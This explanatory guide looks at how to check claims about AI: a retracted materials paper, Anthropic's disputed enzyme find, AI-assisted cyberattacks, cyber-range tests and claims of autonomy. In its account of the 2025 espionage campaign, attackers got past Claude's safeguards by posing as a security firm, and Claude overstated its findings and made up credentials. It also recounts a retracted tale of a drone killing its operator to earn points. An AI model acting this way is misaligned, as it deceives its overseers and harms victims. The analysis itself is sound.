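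In January 2025 a computer scientist with experience of materials research raised doubts about the paper with Acemoglu and Autor, who took them to MIT. In May the university announced that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". It asked the preprint server and the journal considering the paper to withdraw it, and said that the author was no longer at MIT. The university gave no details of its review's findings, citing student privacy law.

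Somebody independent had to confirm with the company that the experiment had taken place. The doubt was about where the numbers came from, so rereading the statistics would probably not have settled it. Economists often agree not to publish a company's name, but an adviser or editor can still ask for it in confidence and call the company.

MIT's statement removes one piece of evidence that AI tools help materials scientists, but it doesn't show that the tools fail to help. Anyone who raised an estimate because of the paper should return it to its earlier value, but has no reason to go below it.

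### Anthropic's 950 agents

On September 23, 2026, Anthropic announced the first result from a new molecular biology laboratory. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says that Claude "autonomously discovered" the system in the DNA of bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria. The system consists of a reverse transcriptase (an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA), a partner gene, and a long array of repeated DNA. Its layout resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defense system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Anthropic calls the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases.

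*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes the many details the company published about the search. Anthropic's team asked Claude to look for new reverse transcriptase systems in a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters. Over 21.5 hours, 949 agent sessions recovered about 200,000 clusters of these enzymes, scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes and filed 19 reports for people to read. ART came from a side investigation, in which an agent reading the raw DNA beside an unusual enzyme noted that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". The agent then counted the repeats, compared them with known systems and searched the literature.

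Lesage's *Claude dit avoir trouvé un système enzymatique inconnu dans l'ADN de bactériophages* (2026) reported that researchers were questioning the word "discovery" within a day. Some objected that Anthropic doesn't know what ART does. Anthropic's scientists had shown that the phage copies the array into distinct short RNAs, but not that the enzyme is active. In published data from one phage, these RNAs made up as much as 8% of its RNA 15 minutes after infection. The biologist Lucas Harrington wrote in a widely shared post that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out its function. Newsroom America's *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article, reports that the magazine agreed with Harrington about the word "discovery" but called sifting 200,000 candidates legitimate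 scientific work, and notable for a general-purpose chatbot.

Harrington's standard is strict, since people noticed CRISPR's repeats long before anyone knew their function, and that observation turned out to matter. But most unexplained patterns don't lead to a gene-editing tool, and in September no experiment suggested that ART would. Feng Zhang, a CRISPR pioneer who reviewed the preprint for Anthropic, was cautiously positive, calling the finding "genuinely intriguing" and worth investigating.

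The dispute over priority was angrier. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times story, reports that a team led by Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a University of Copenhagen scientist, had been sharing its research with Claude, and that Anthropic's finding matched that work. Mestre said the team had studied the same enzymes for four years and had known about the repeats for more than a year. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026) adds that the team had not published its findings. Mestre feared that Anthropic had trained later models on the unpublished material.

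Anthropic answered that it knew of no published work describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on any users' transcripts, and that its biology team has no access to them. The announcement had already credited earlier studies with identifying the enzyme, and said that Claude "appears to be the first to notice" the array and the partner gene, as quoted in *An AI Went Looking Through DNA and Found Something Humans Had Missed* (Manney, 2026).

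Mestre and Anthropic could both be right about the dates. If Mestre's team did see the repeats first, Claude's finding would be new to the literature but not to the specialists, and no literature search could have revealed the earlier observation. The result would then resemble Aletheia's rediscovery of van Doorn's argument, except that van Doorn had posted a comment. It is harder to establish whether Claude found the repeats independently. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues cite session transcripts in which Claude spots the repeats by examining the DNA directly. That supports Anthropic's account, but outsiders would need to inspect the training data to rule out earlier exposure. The dispute was still in the news in mid-October, when Sabah's *Yapay zekadan 'çalıntı bilimsel keşif' iddiası* (2026) described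 it as a crisis over ownership and ethics.

Anthropic's own documents also support a narrower claim of autonomy. According to the announcement, the scientists contributed only the initial prompt and the laboratory work. The technical report says the search ran without human intervention but, as Bot Mutiny points out, it also says that in the next phase "the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said Claude "mostly, though not entirely" found the system. A reader of both documents on September 23 could have revised the claim without waiting for biologists to object.

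### Reports that begin with a hit rate

When researchers report their failures, critics have less to find later. On November 24, 2026, OpenAI published *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, about proteins designed to stick to chosen target molecules. About 11% of the designs did so in laboratory tests, according to UA.News, which summarized a report by *Nature*'s news staff. OpenAI also disclosed that specialized biology models had helped to supply sequences and choose candidates. Readers therefore knew from the start that most of the designs had failed and that the general-purpose model had not worked alone.

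Anthropic had done something similar in August. Its *Claude accelerates protein design* reports hit rates of over 20% across 15 targets for two of the company's models, with rates for individual targets ranging from 0% to 90%. Two outside laboratories tested the proteins, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*.

These figures are not enough to conclude that Claude is twice as good as GPT-6 at designing proteins. Some targets give hit rates of 90% and others give none, so the average depends heavily on which targets a company picks. Anthropic mostly chose common benchmark targets, so readers can at least compare its results with published rates for the same targets. The hit rate also depends on how many designs a team discards before testing, since testing only the best few of thousands of sequences will give a higher rate than testing them all.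 Binding is also only an early step toward a drug, because a protein can bind to its target and have no useful effect.

### When each check became possible

Slow experiments account for surprisingly little of the delay in these cases. Someone with the right knowledge and access to the right records could have found most of the problems by the day of the announcement.

| Claim | Check that would have caught the problem | When it became possible | When the challenge or revision came |
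|---|---|---|---|
| A-Lab: 41 new compounds | Have a crystallographer refit the X-ray data and compare the results with known disordered materials | At publication, November 2023 | Critics' analysis in 2024, correction in 2026 |
| Google: better chip layouts | Have outsiders run well-tuned older methods on the same designs | Partly in January 2022, with the release of code; still impossible for Google's own chips | Outside test in 2023; dispute unresolved |
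| Co-scientist: a decade's work in two days | Read the papers that the system was working from | At the announcement, February 2025 | Soon afterward |
| Toner-Rodgers: 44% more materials | Confirm the experiment with the company | Before posting, November 2024 | May 2025 |
| Anthropic: a new enzyme system | Ask several specialists about unpublished work | Before the announcement, September 2026 | Four days after the announcement |
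| Anthropic: a CRISPR-like system | Test whether the enzyme is active, and what happens to the phage without it | Only after further laboratory work | Function unknown at the announcement |

Asking one expert to review a result may not be enough. Zhang reviewed Anthropic's preprint, yet the question of priority came up only after Mestre read about the result. Companies have reason to keep such reviews small, because each additional reader might leak the news or be a competitor.

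Forecasters shouldn't wait for a journal to act. The chemists' objections to the A-Lab paper were available about two years before the correction and were specific enough for another crystallographer to check. But early objections don't always prevail. *Nature* put a warning on Google's chip paper and removed it a year later, so anyone who had treated the warning as a retraction would have had to revise that judgment.

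## Check what the AI contributed to a reported cyberattack or security finding

Outsiders can rarely examine a cyberattack the way a trained reader can examine a proof. Victims usually stay anonymous, and when attackers use a commercial AI model, the best record of what the model did is in the private logs of the company that runs it. If that company reports that AI did most of the work, readers have little besides its wording to work out what "most" means.

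### What the 80 to 90% counts

The best-known report of this kind is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 13, 2025). It describes how a group that Anthropic believes works for the Chinese state used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, against about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. The group got into a few of them. Anthropic wrote that AI had performed "80-90% of the campaign", with people stepping in at perhaps four to six critical decision points per hacking campaign.

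In a longer report with the same title, Anthropic uses the percentage more narrowly, crediting Claude with 80 to 90% of the "tactical" work, apparently the hands-on steps after people have picked a target. The company inferred this share from the tempo, volume and pattern of requests, and didn't publish the calculation. It put the human part at 10 to 20% of "total effort", but that total seems to leave out much of the work people did before the attacks began. That work included building the harness that split each attack into tasks and passed them to Claude. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, called building it the hardest part of the entire system.

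Even for the attacks themselves, the AI's share depends on whether one counts time or decisions. In Anthropic's example of Claude finding and exploiting a weakness, the AI worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes, so the AI accounted for at least 86% of the working time in that stage. But people made nearly all the decisions to go further. The operator approved the break-in, and people also decided whether to use stolen passwords and which data to take.

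Neither count measures how much difference the AI made. Klein estimated that the same work would otherwise have taken a team of about ten. That kind of figure is more useful, but Anthropic didn't explain how it was calculated. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, objected that outsiders couldn't tell which tasks AI had sped up and which standard tools would have handled anyway. Her objection is fair, since Anthropic itself reported that the attackers relied overwhelmingly on standard open-source tools.

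Klein also cited the group's working hours, mostly nine to six with weekends off, as evidence that it was Chinese. Those hours may mean that the operators had to stay close by, since a system that needed almost no supervision could have run all night. Anthropic's full report says that Claude "frequently overstated findings" and sometimes made up data, including passwords that didn't work, so somebody had to check its results. The public summary mentions only occasional errors.

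Anthropic corrected the summary a day after publishing it, changing its claim that the AI had made "thousands of requests per second" to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second". The original rate was too high by a factor of perhaps a thousand. The correction matters because Anthropic treats the pace of the requests as proof that an autonomous model was at work. Several requests per second is too fast for a person at a keyboard, but an ordinary script can easily manage it.

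Journalists also introduced errors. CyberScoop reported in the opening sentence of its article that the group had breached at least 30 organizations, but that was the number it had targeted. If Anthropic's "handful" of successes means three to five, the success rate was between about 10% and 17%.

### The evidence Anthropic kept private

Security companies that report an attack usually publish "indicators of compromise", technical traces such as file signatures and server addresses that let other organizations check their own networks. Anthropic published none. The British researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that this left defenders with nothing to act on, and that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and already detectable with existing tools. Klein replied that Anthropic had given the indicators to companies and research labs that have information-sharing agreements with it, but that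 this was "not something that we wanted to share with the general public", which doesn't really explain why.

The Stack pointed out that others had published more. A month earlier, the security firm Volexity had published technical traces from a suspected Chinese group and explained why it suspected the group used AI, citing among other things the group's "nonsensical decisions". Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, went further than most critics and accused Anthropic of using dubious studies to scare people into regulating open-source models out of existence. Meta released open models, so LeCun also had a stake. The report could be accurate even if he was right about Anthropic's motive.

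Publishing the indicators would have answered Beaumont, but it wouldn't have settled how autonomous the attack was. The indicators could help show that the attack happened and who was behind it, while the evidence of how much Claude did is in the session logs. An outside expert could read the logs in confidence and report how often people stepped in.

Several critics accepted most of the story and disputed only the percentage. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, called the operation "a hybrid model" in which people supervised the critical decisions. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University thought the account was probably overstated but found some details believable, including the low number of successful break-ins. Ajao saw cause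 for concern either way.

### What the next year added

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) repeatedly updated its view of AI-assisted attacks in the autumn of 2026. On September 22, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. The position was much the same on November 3, when *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) covered the agency's annual report. Three weeks later, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the NCSC announced "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks and said it had begun in September, when no comparable rise had yet been observed.

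These attacks support something each side said in 2025. Anthropic had predicted that many more attackers would use the techniques it described, and organizations in several sectors now report attacks by AI agents. Beaumont had said the techniques were ordinary, and the NCSC found none of the weaknesses involved were "new or novel". The agency also blamed the wide availability of ready-made attack frameworks, which attackers combine with cheap open models. In 2025, people had to build such a framework themselves, and this was the hardest part of the operation. A new attacker may now skip most of that work.

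None of this tests the 80 to 90% figure for the 2025 campaign, which still depends on Anthropic's interpretation of its own logs. A forecaster can reasonably treat the campaign as an early case of a real trend and give the percentage very little weight.

### PromptLock came from a university

Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment to restore them. On August 27, 2025, the security company ESET announced that it had discovered the first AI-powered ransomware, which it named PromptLock (ESET, 2025). ESET had found samples on VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files for analysis. The program ran one of OpenAI's freely available models and gave it prompts that the program's makers had written in advance. The model then wrote scripts to search, copy and encrypt files.

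The makers turned out to be academics at New York University. According to iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware*, the confusion arose when the team uploaded its prototype to VirusTotal. On September 3, ESET (2025) added a note to its research post saying that the university's prototype closely resembled the samples. It maintained that PromptLock was the first known case of AI-powered ransomware.

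ESET has a point, because its technical description didn't change. It had also written from the start, in the second paragraph of its post, that PromptLock was probably a proof of concept or unfinished work and that nobody had seen it in a real attack. The revision concerns who made the program and why. People who took "first AI-powered ransomware" to mean that criminals had begun using it should drop that inference.

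SecurityWeek's *PromptLock Only PoC, but AI-Powered Ransomware Is Real* reported the correction but also noted that hackers were already using AI in extortion attacks, so forecasters shouldn't conclude that criminals weren't using AI.

### Eight gangs and 80% of ransomware

A much worse claim came from the MIT Sloan School of Management in April 2025. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025) said that AI was driving 80% of ransomware attacks. The exact figure was 80.83%, or 2,272 of 2,811 recorded attacks, which sounds as though someone had checked each attack for the use of AI.

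The figure of 2,272 counts every attack by eight gangs that the paper labels "AI-enabled", whether or not AI played any part in the attack. The evidence for the labels could also be thin. The paper attributes 314 attacks in 2024 to a gang called Akira and cites a web page whose title describes Akira as "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025".

The denominator is also flawed. Siegel and colleagues present 2,811 as the total number of recorded ransomware attacks, but adding up the 2024 attacks in their own table of ten leading "AI-associated" gangs gives exactly that number. The eight gangs account for 2,272 of these attacks, and Play and Medusa account for the remaining 539. The 80.83% therefore appears to be the eight gangs' share of attacks by those ten gangs, leaving out every other gang.

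The paper also describes WannaCry and NotPetya, two outbreaks from 2017, as AI-powered attacks. TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* reports that Marcus Hutchins, who helped stop WannaCry, was among the experts who mocked the research. Beaumont dismissed the findings as almost complete nonsense. Two of the four authors worked for Safe Security, which sells cyber-risk software and stood to gain from alarming figures.

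The claim grew stronger as people repeated it. One passage in the paper attributes the attacks to "threat actors utilizing AI", which describes the gangs rather than each attack. By September, *When Ransomware Meets AI* (Sivesind, 2025) reported that AI had powered the attacks themselves, and that this was "based on comprehensive, real-world data". After the criticism, MIT Sloan removed the paper and gave the accompanying blog post a more neutral title, according to Techzine. The paper contained almost no information about the real share of ransomware attacks that involved AI, which could have been high or low.

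### Flaws that are reported, confirmed or fixed

AI companies also publish counts of the software flaws their models find. These counts depend on whether they include every flaw a model reports, only those someone has confirmed are real, or only those the software's maintainers have fixed.

An unconfirmed report can be worthless. According to The Stack, Jason Clinton, then Anthropic's chief information security officer, claimed in 2024 that the company's Opus model could find complex vulnerabilities with "trivial prompting". Security researcher Sean Heelan pointed out that the model seemed to have invented both the bug in Clinton's example and the patch for it. Models have improved enormously since then, but someone still has to confirm their findings.

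Suppose a company's public ledger of flaws found by its AI lists 200 as fixed and another 4,800 as reported to maintainers. Someone counting the flaws the AI had found could take either 200 or 5,000 from the ledger on the same day. The number of real flaws should be somewhere in between.

Only 4% of the flaws in this example are marked as fixed, but the other 96% aren't necessarily false alarms. Some may be waiting for a busy volunteer to read the report, and others may be hard to fix, duplicates, or too minor to bother with. The percentage also falls whenever the company sends out a large new batch, even if maintainers are working faster. It would be fairer to take the flaws reported in one month and count how many of them maintainers had confirmed, rejected or fixed 90 days later.

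None of these counts measures harm. In the speech that Martin covered on November 3, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said that the Linux kernel project alone had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in the previous month. Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attackers exploiting flaws. Later in November, the NCSC announced a marked rise in attacks, but attackers were using familiar weaknesses, so the rise doesn't show that newly found flaws were to blame.

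### Twelve break-ins at Zero Energy

On December 1, 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a cyber result in which the AI's contribution is much easier to identify. The test used a cyber range, a simulated computer network where models can attempt attacks without harming anyone. In April, AISI had reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish an earlier range, a small and weakly defended company network, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI then spent five months building a harder range, called Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. The new range follows many of the usual recommendations for defending a network, and the builders didn't deliberately add a way in.

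AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke in on every completed run without human help. The times and costs below come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
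| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | Not applicable | Not applicable |

The five hours in Constantin's title is the time of the fastest run, about a third of the median. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) explains that GPT-6 Astra has 11 runs because an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth. That article's title is also misleading, because GPT-6.2 Astra attacked the same network 12 times and didn't pass 12 different tests. Even if the model's true success rate on Zero Energy were only 78%, it would still succeed in all 12 runs about one time in 20. Forecasters can be much less certain how it would do on a different network, and more runs on this one wouldn't reduce that uncertainty much.

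AISI stated the main limits itself. It tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, and the abstract of *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that the results "do not reflect performance where safeguards are engaged". Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists two other limits: no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

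Switching off the safeguards is the right choice for finding out what a model can do, but the 12 successes therefore don't show what a customer could get the public version to do. The public version may still be of some use to attackers, since the espionage group of 2025 got around Claude's safeguards by pretending to work for a legitimate security company. Testing without defenders probably overstates the models' abilities more than switching off the safeguards does. The median attack lasted over 15 hours, which would give an alert security team a fair amount of time to notice it.

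The effect of the setup error is the hardest to judge, because the error gave the model access it wasn't supposed to have at the start. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same advantage and still failed every time, the extra access can't have been enough by itself, but it could still have turned a partial success into a complete one for the stronger models. AISI could find out by correcting the error and rerunning the test.

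OpenAI believes that both models have reached the cyber capability level it calls "Critical", and Constantin reports that AISI sees its results as evidence for this. OpenAI had earlier written only that it couldn't rule out this level for an upcoming Astra model. Under OpenAI's definition, a model qualifies if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Zero Energy is good evidence about the second ability, but it can't establish the first because it is a single simulated network.

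## Check how much a machine or agent did without people

Because the AI Security Institute ran the test itself, it could report that nobody helped the models at Zero Energy. Outside a test, "autonomous" is usually somebody's description of an event few people saw, and the word can mean several things. For example, a car with nobody in the driver's seat may have an employee in the passenger seat, and a program that AI agents wrote alone may run only because a person fixed it the next day.

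### Five ways people take part

People can be involved in the work of a car, a weapon or a software agent in the same five ways.

| Human involvement | Vehicle | Weapon | Software agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the goal | A passenger enters a destination | A commander picks an area and a type of target | A user writes the task |
| Choosing among attempts | The company shows its best test drive | The maker shows the one trial that hit | A developer runs the agent five times and keeps one result |
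| Supervising live | An employee watches the road | An operator watches the video feed | An engineer watches the log |
| Stepping in | The employee stops the car | The operator approves or cancels the strike | The engineer corrects the plan |
| Repairing afterwards | A worker collects a stranded car | A gunner hits what the drone missed | A programmer fixes the code |

The more of these tasks people did, the less autonomous the system was. It is best to record each separately, because a single figure can hide the differences between them, as Anthropic's 80 to 90% for the espionage campaign did. The first row rarely distinguishes cases, since people nearly always choose the goal. The second is the easiest to miss, because the attempt shown looks the same whether it was the only one or the best of fifty. Supervision matters even when the supervisor never intervenes, since a company may let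 a system try something only because somebody is there to stop it.

### Drones in Libya

In March 2021 the UN Panel of Experts on Libya published a report on violations of the country's arms embargo. One passage describes an offensive that the Turkish-backed government in Tripoli began on March 27, 2020. The panel wrote that supply convoys and retreating enemy soldiers were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by unmanned combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2". The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish drone with four rotors that circles over an area, dives at a target and explodes. According to the panel, the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition".

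The passage doesn't establish that a drone chose to attack anybody. The word "or" leaves open which weapons hit which targets, and "programmed" describes how somebody set the drones up, not how a particular strike happened. The panel also didn't write that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone. Its next paragraph does mention "significant casualties", which The Verge, in an article reprinted in Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, took to be soldiers. But the panel had just named the Pantsir missile systems, and it added that the casualties occurred even when "these" were working in a "passive electro-optical role", which can only describe equipment.

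The headlines came almost three months later. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) cautioned that it wasn't clear whether any soldiers had died. Connecticut Public (2021) carried an NPR story under a headline about a first battlefield killing, but the text acknowledged that the panel had not explicitly reported a death. The story dated the attack to March 2020, when the offensive began. The panel's weapons list records the Kargu-2 as identified on May 27, though it could have been in use earlier.

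Even if a drone did attack by itself, it may not have been the first weapon to do so. In a statement that Rešlová also reprints, the International Committee of the Red Cross describes autonomous weapons as those that, once activated by a person, select and attack targets without human intervention. Israel's Harpy, developed in the 1980s, seems to qualify because it circles until it detects an enemy radar and then dives at it. The panel's list includes a Harpy identified in Libya seven weeks before the Kargu-2. A weapon that picks out people by image recognition would be new. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) explains that the Kargu-2, unlike the Harpy, is meant for use against people.

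Turkish officials and the manufacturer, STM, denied that the drones had attacked without an operator's decision. Military sources told Al-Monitor, in *Turkish drone sets off international buzz over 'killer robots'* (2021), that the drones flew to the target area by themselves and that operators then decided whether to strike. STM's chief executive also insisted that an operator has to press a button, according to EurAsian Times. But TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report* quotes the Turkish official İsmail Demir as saying that even navigation to the target is under human control, which doesn't quite match the military sources' account. Demir conceded that Turkey could technically field the autonomous capability. All of these people had reasons to deny its use, though STM also had a marketing reason to advertise it.

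Witnesses couldn't have determined whether the drones attacked autonomously, because "an autonomous drone looks just like a non-autonomous one," as the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, wrote in *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*. The institute added that programming the mission is itself a form of human control. The drones' settings and logs might show whether an operator approved each strike, but nobody has published them. Zachary Kallenborn, whose article had helped to start the coverage, told George Mason University in *Autonomous weapons aren’t science fiction* (2021) that "we don't know if the weapon was used autonomously to attack people". The panel's passage is fairly good evidence that a weapon sold with autonomous capability reached a battlefield, but weak evidence that anyone used that capability there.

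### A simulation that nobody ran

The Libya case involved a real weapon, but a US Air Force colonel's story about a drone did not. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a London conference about a drone that earned points for destroying missile sites. "We were training it in simulation," he said, according to Verdict. In his account, when the operator told the drone to spare a target, it killed the operator because the operator was keeping it from earning points. Jalopnik's *Colonel "Misspoke", AI Drone Didn't Actually 'Kill' A Human Operator* quotes the next part of his story, in which the trainers penalized killing the operator and the drone destroyed the communication tower instead.

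On June 2 the Royal Aeronautical Society, which had hosted the conference, added a correction to its blog post about the talk. Daily Kos' *AI Drone Operator Frags Its Commanding Officer* (2023) reproduces the text. Hamilton said he had misspoken and that the story was a thought experiment from outside the military. "We've never run that experiment," he told the society. The Air Force said the remarks "were taken out of context and were meant to be anecdotal", according to Fox News' *Air Force pushes back on claim that military AI drone sim killed*.

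Missing context doesn't explain much here, since Hamilton had said "we trained the system". His own correction is more convincing. The story has no place on the scale because no drone, real or simulated, did anything. It may still be a reasonable argument about what could go wrong when a system earns points for the wrong thing, but the talk is not a recorded case of that happening. Asking which model the Air Force had tested, and when, would probably have exposed the problem before the story spread.

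### Devin's freelance job

Software is easier to investigate because viewers can often repeat the task. In March 2024 the start-up Cognition released a programming agent called Devin. Wu (2024) described it in *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer* as a "tireless, skilled teammate" that could carry out engineering tasks requiring thousands of decisions. One of Cognition's videos showed Devin apparently completing a paid job from the freelance website Upwork.

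The programmer Carl Brown went through that video step by step in April. According to The Information's summary of his main findings, Devin didn't do what the customer had asked for, probably introduced the bugs it fixed, and seems to have spent more than six hours on half an hour's work. The customer wanted instructions for running an existing program on a rented server. The program's notes already contained instructions that worked after a one-line change, so there was little need to write code.

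These findings don't show that a person secretly helped, and Devin may well have worked alone for all six hours. Devin failed the intended task in the video, which is a separate issue from its autonomy, and a long list of completed steps made the work look more impressive than it was. Viewers also couldn't tell how many other jobs Cognition had tried before choosing this one.

At launch, Cognition also made a more sober claim, that Devin could resolve 13.86% of a set of real software problems from start to finish, according to *Thoughts On A Month With Devin*, in which researchers at the lab Answer.AI describe their own trial. This was a notable result for early 2024, but it meant that Devin failed on about six problems out of seven. Answer.AI gave Devin 20 tasks and recorded 3 successes, 14 failures and 3 inconclusive results. TweakTown's *World's 'first AI software engineer' fails 85% of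 its assigned tasks* counts the inconclusive results as failures. If only the 14 recorded failures count, Devin failed 70% of the 20 tasks. Both figures describe a product that is now long out of date.

### The browser that didn't compile

A much larger claim of autonomy came from Cursor, which makes programming tools. On January 14, 2026, in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, its engineer Wilson Lin described an experiment in which hundreds of agents tried to build a web browser. Lin said they ran for close to a week and wrote over a million lines of code. Chief executive Michael Truell's post that the browser "kind of works" got over 6 million views. Goldman (2026), in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI to build*, reported the story under a headline that added "with no human help".

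Two days after Lin's post, an anonymous programmer tried to compile the published code into a program that a computer can run, but the attempt failed with 34 errors. The programmer then tested the last 100 saved versions and found that none compiled cleanly. embedding-shapes (2026), in *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence*, concluded that the browser had seemingly never compiled.

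That conclusion went too far. The project had nearly 30,000 saved versions, so the test covered only about 0.3% of them. Lin later explained in Willison (2026), *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, that requiring every version to compile would have slowed the agents down, so Cursor let them introduce small errors that other agents usually fixed a few versions later. If hundreds of agents are doing this at once, there may nearly always be an error somewhere. This accounts for the failed versions, but not for why Cursor announced the browser without pointing to a version that worked.

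The code did compile within days. Willison (2026), in a post also called *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, describes following newly added instructions on January 19 and getting a working window. Google's home page looked mostly right, apart from unstyled buttons and a huge stray plus sign.

It is less clear who made the repairs. On Hacker News, the anonymous critic, posting as embedding-shape, noticed that the names and email addresses attached to recent changes kept switching, and suspected that people had patched the code by hand. Under a reply from Lin's account, wilsonzlin, another user found a repair in which Cursor's own agent had been at least somewhat involved. Neither observation settles who made the repairs, and even a repair made by an agent would count as human intervention if a person had just told it what to fix.

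Lin says that once a run starts, "there's actually no way to steer it", and people can only stop it. But the longest run lasted about a week, and the whole research project took about three. Between runs, Cursor's staff could change the harness and the instructions, and they divided the browser into separate streams of work. The project therefore had human help, even though one run went about a week without steering.

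"From scratch" also needs qualifying. The Hacker News thread lists several components that people had written, including parts of Servo, an existing browser engine. Lin told Willison that the agents had picked nearly all of these themselves, and that he had never specified how much they should write on their own. Critics who called the result a wrapper for Servo overstated the problem. Willison thought the obvious display errors showed that the agents had not just wrapped an existing engine.

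Even the reported amount of code varies. Lin wrote of over a million lines and Truell of more than three million. Buntz (2026), in *Cursor is using AI to build the next Cursor*, explains that the project contains 3.16 million lines of Rust code, counting other people's libraries and test material. The same article reports that a software-quality firm gave the code 1.3 out of 5 for maintainability, among the worst 5% of systems the firm has assessed.

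The anonymous critic then built a browser too, directing a single agent over three days. It has 20,000 lines and uses no outside Rust libraries (Willison, 2026, *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*). This is strong evidence of what AI can do when a person steers it, but no evidence of what thousands of agents can do alone. Cursor's browser does support a limited claim about agents working alone, which is that they can work for days without direction and produce something that displays real web pages, at least after repairs that either a person or an agent may have made.

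### Posts on Moltbook

Moltbook opened in late January 2026 as a social network where only AI agents were supposed to post. People soon shared screenshots that appeared to show agents founding a religion and discussing how to communicate without humans reading. Many people thought the posts were spontaneous.

Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute checked three of the most popular screenshots about private communication. Two were linked to people marketing messaging apps for AI, and the third showed a post that didn't exist. The security company Wiz then found that Moltbook's database was exposed. About 17,000 people were behind the 1.5 million registered agents, and nothing on the site checked whether a poster was an AI.

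Agents probably wrote a great many of the posts. But an owner can tell an agent what to write about or what personality to adopt, and the resulting post looks the same as an unprompted one. Readers then share the strangest examples from hundreds of thousands of attempts. Showing that a post was spontaneous would require the agent's instructions and its log.

### No driver, no monitor and no remote help

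"Driverless" has at least three meanings. It can mean that nobody is in the driver's seat, that no employee is in the car, or that nobody is helping remotely. Tesla's robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, met only the first definition when it launched in June 2025. An employee sat in the front passenger seat, watched the road and could stop the car. Tesla began giving some rides without this monitor in January 2026. Forecasters could therefore date Tesla's first driverless service to either month, depending on which definition they used.

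Waymo's robotaxis carry passengers with no employee in the car, so they meet the first two. When a car's software can't determine what to do, for example which lane is open, it can request help from a remote worker. Waymo says these workers give advice and the car does the driving. The number of these requests per mile would be a useful measure of autonomy, and a crash rate can't replace it.

Waymo's best-known figure is its crash rate. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports the company's finding that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. That is enough driving to compare injuries, but it is much less useful for comparing deaths, because American drivers average a little over one death per 100 million miles, or only about three over the same distance.

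Crash rates vary widely between cities and types of road. Waymo has done most of its driving on city streets in places with little snow, so the percentage could be quite different on rural roads in winter. The average for human drivers includes people who are drunk, tired or driving old cars, so a sober driver in a new car would be harder to beat. On the other hand, people leave many minor crashes unreported, while Waymo has to report nearly all of its own, which makes the human record look better than it is. The 82% also measures the whole service, including the remote workers, so it doesn't show how safe the cars would be without them.

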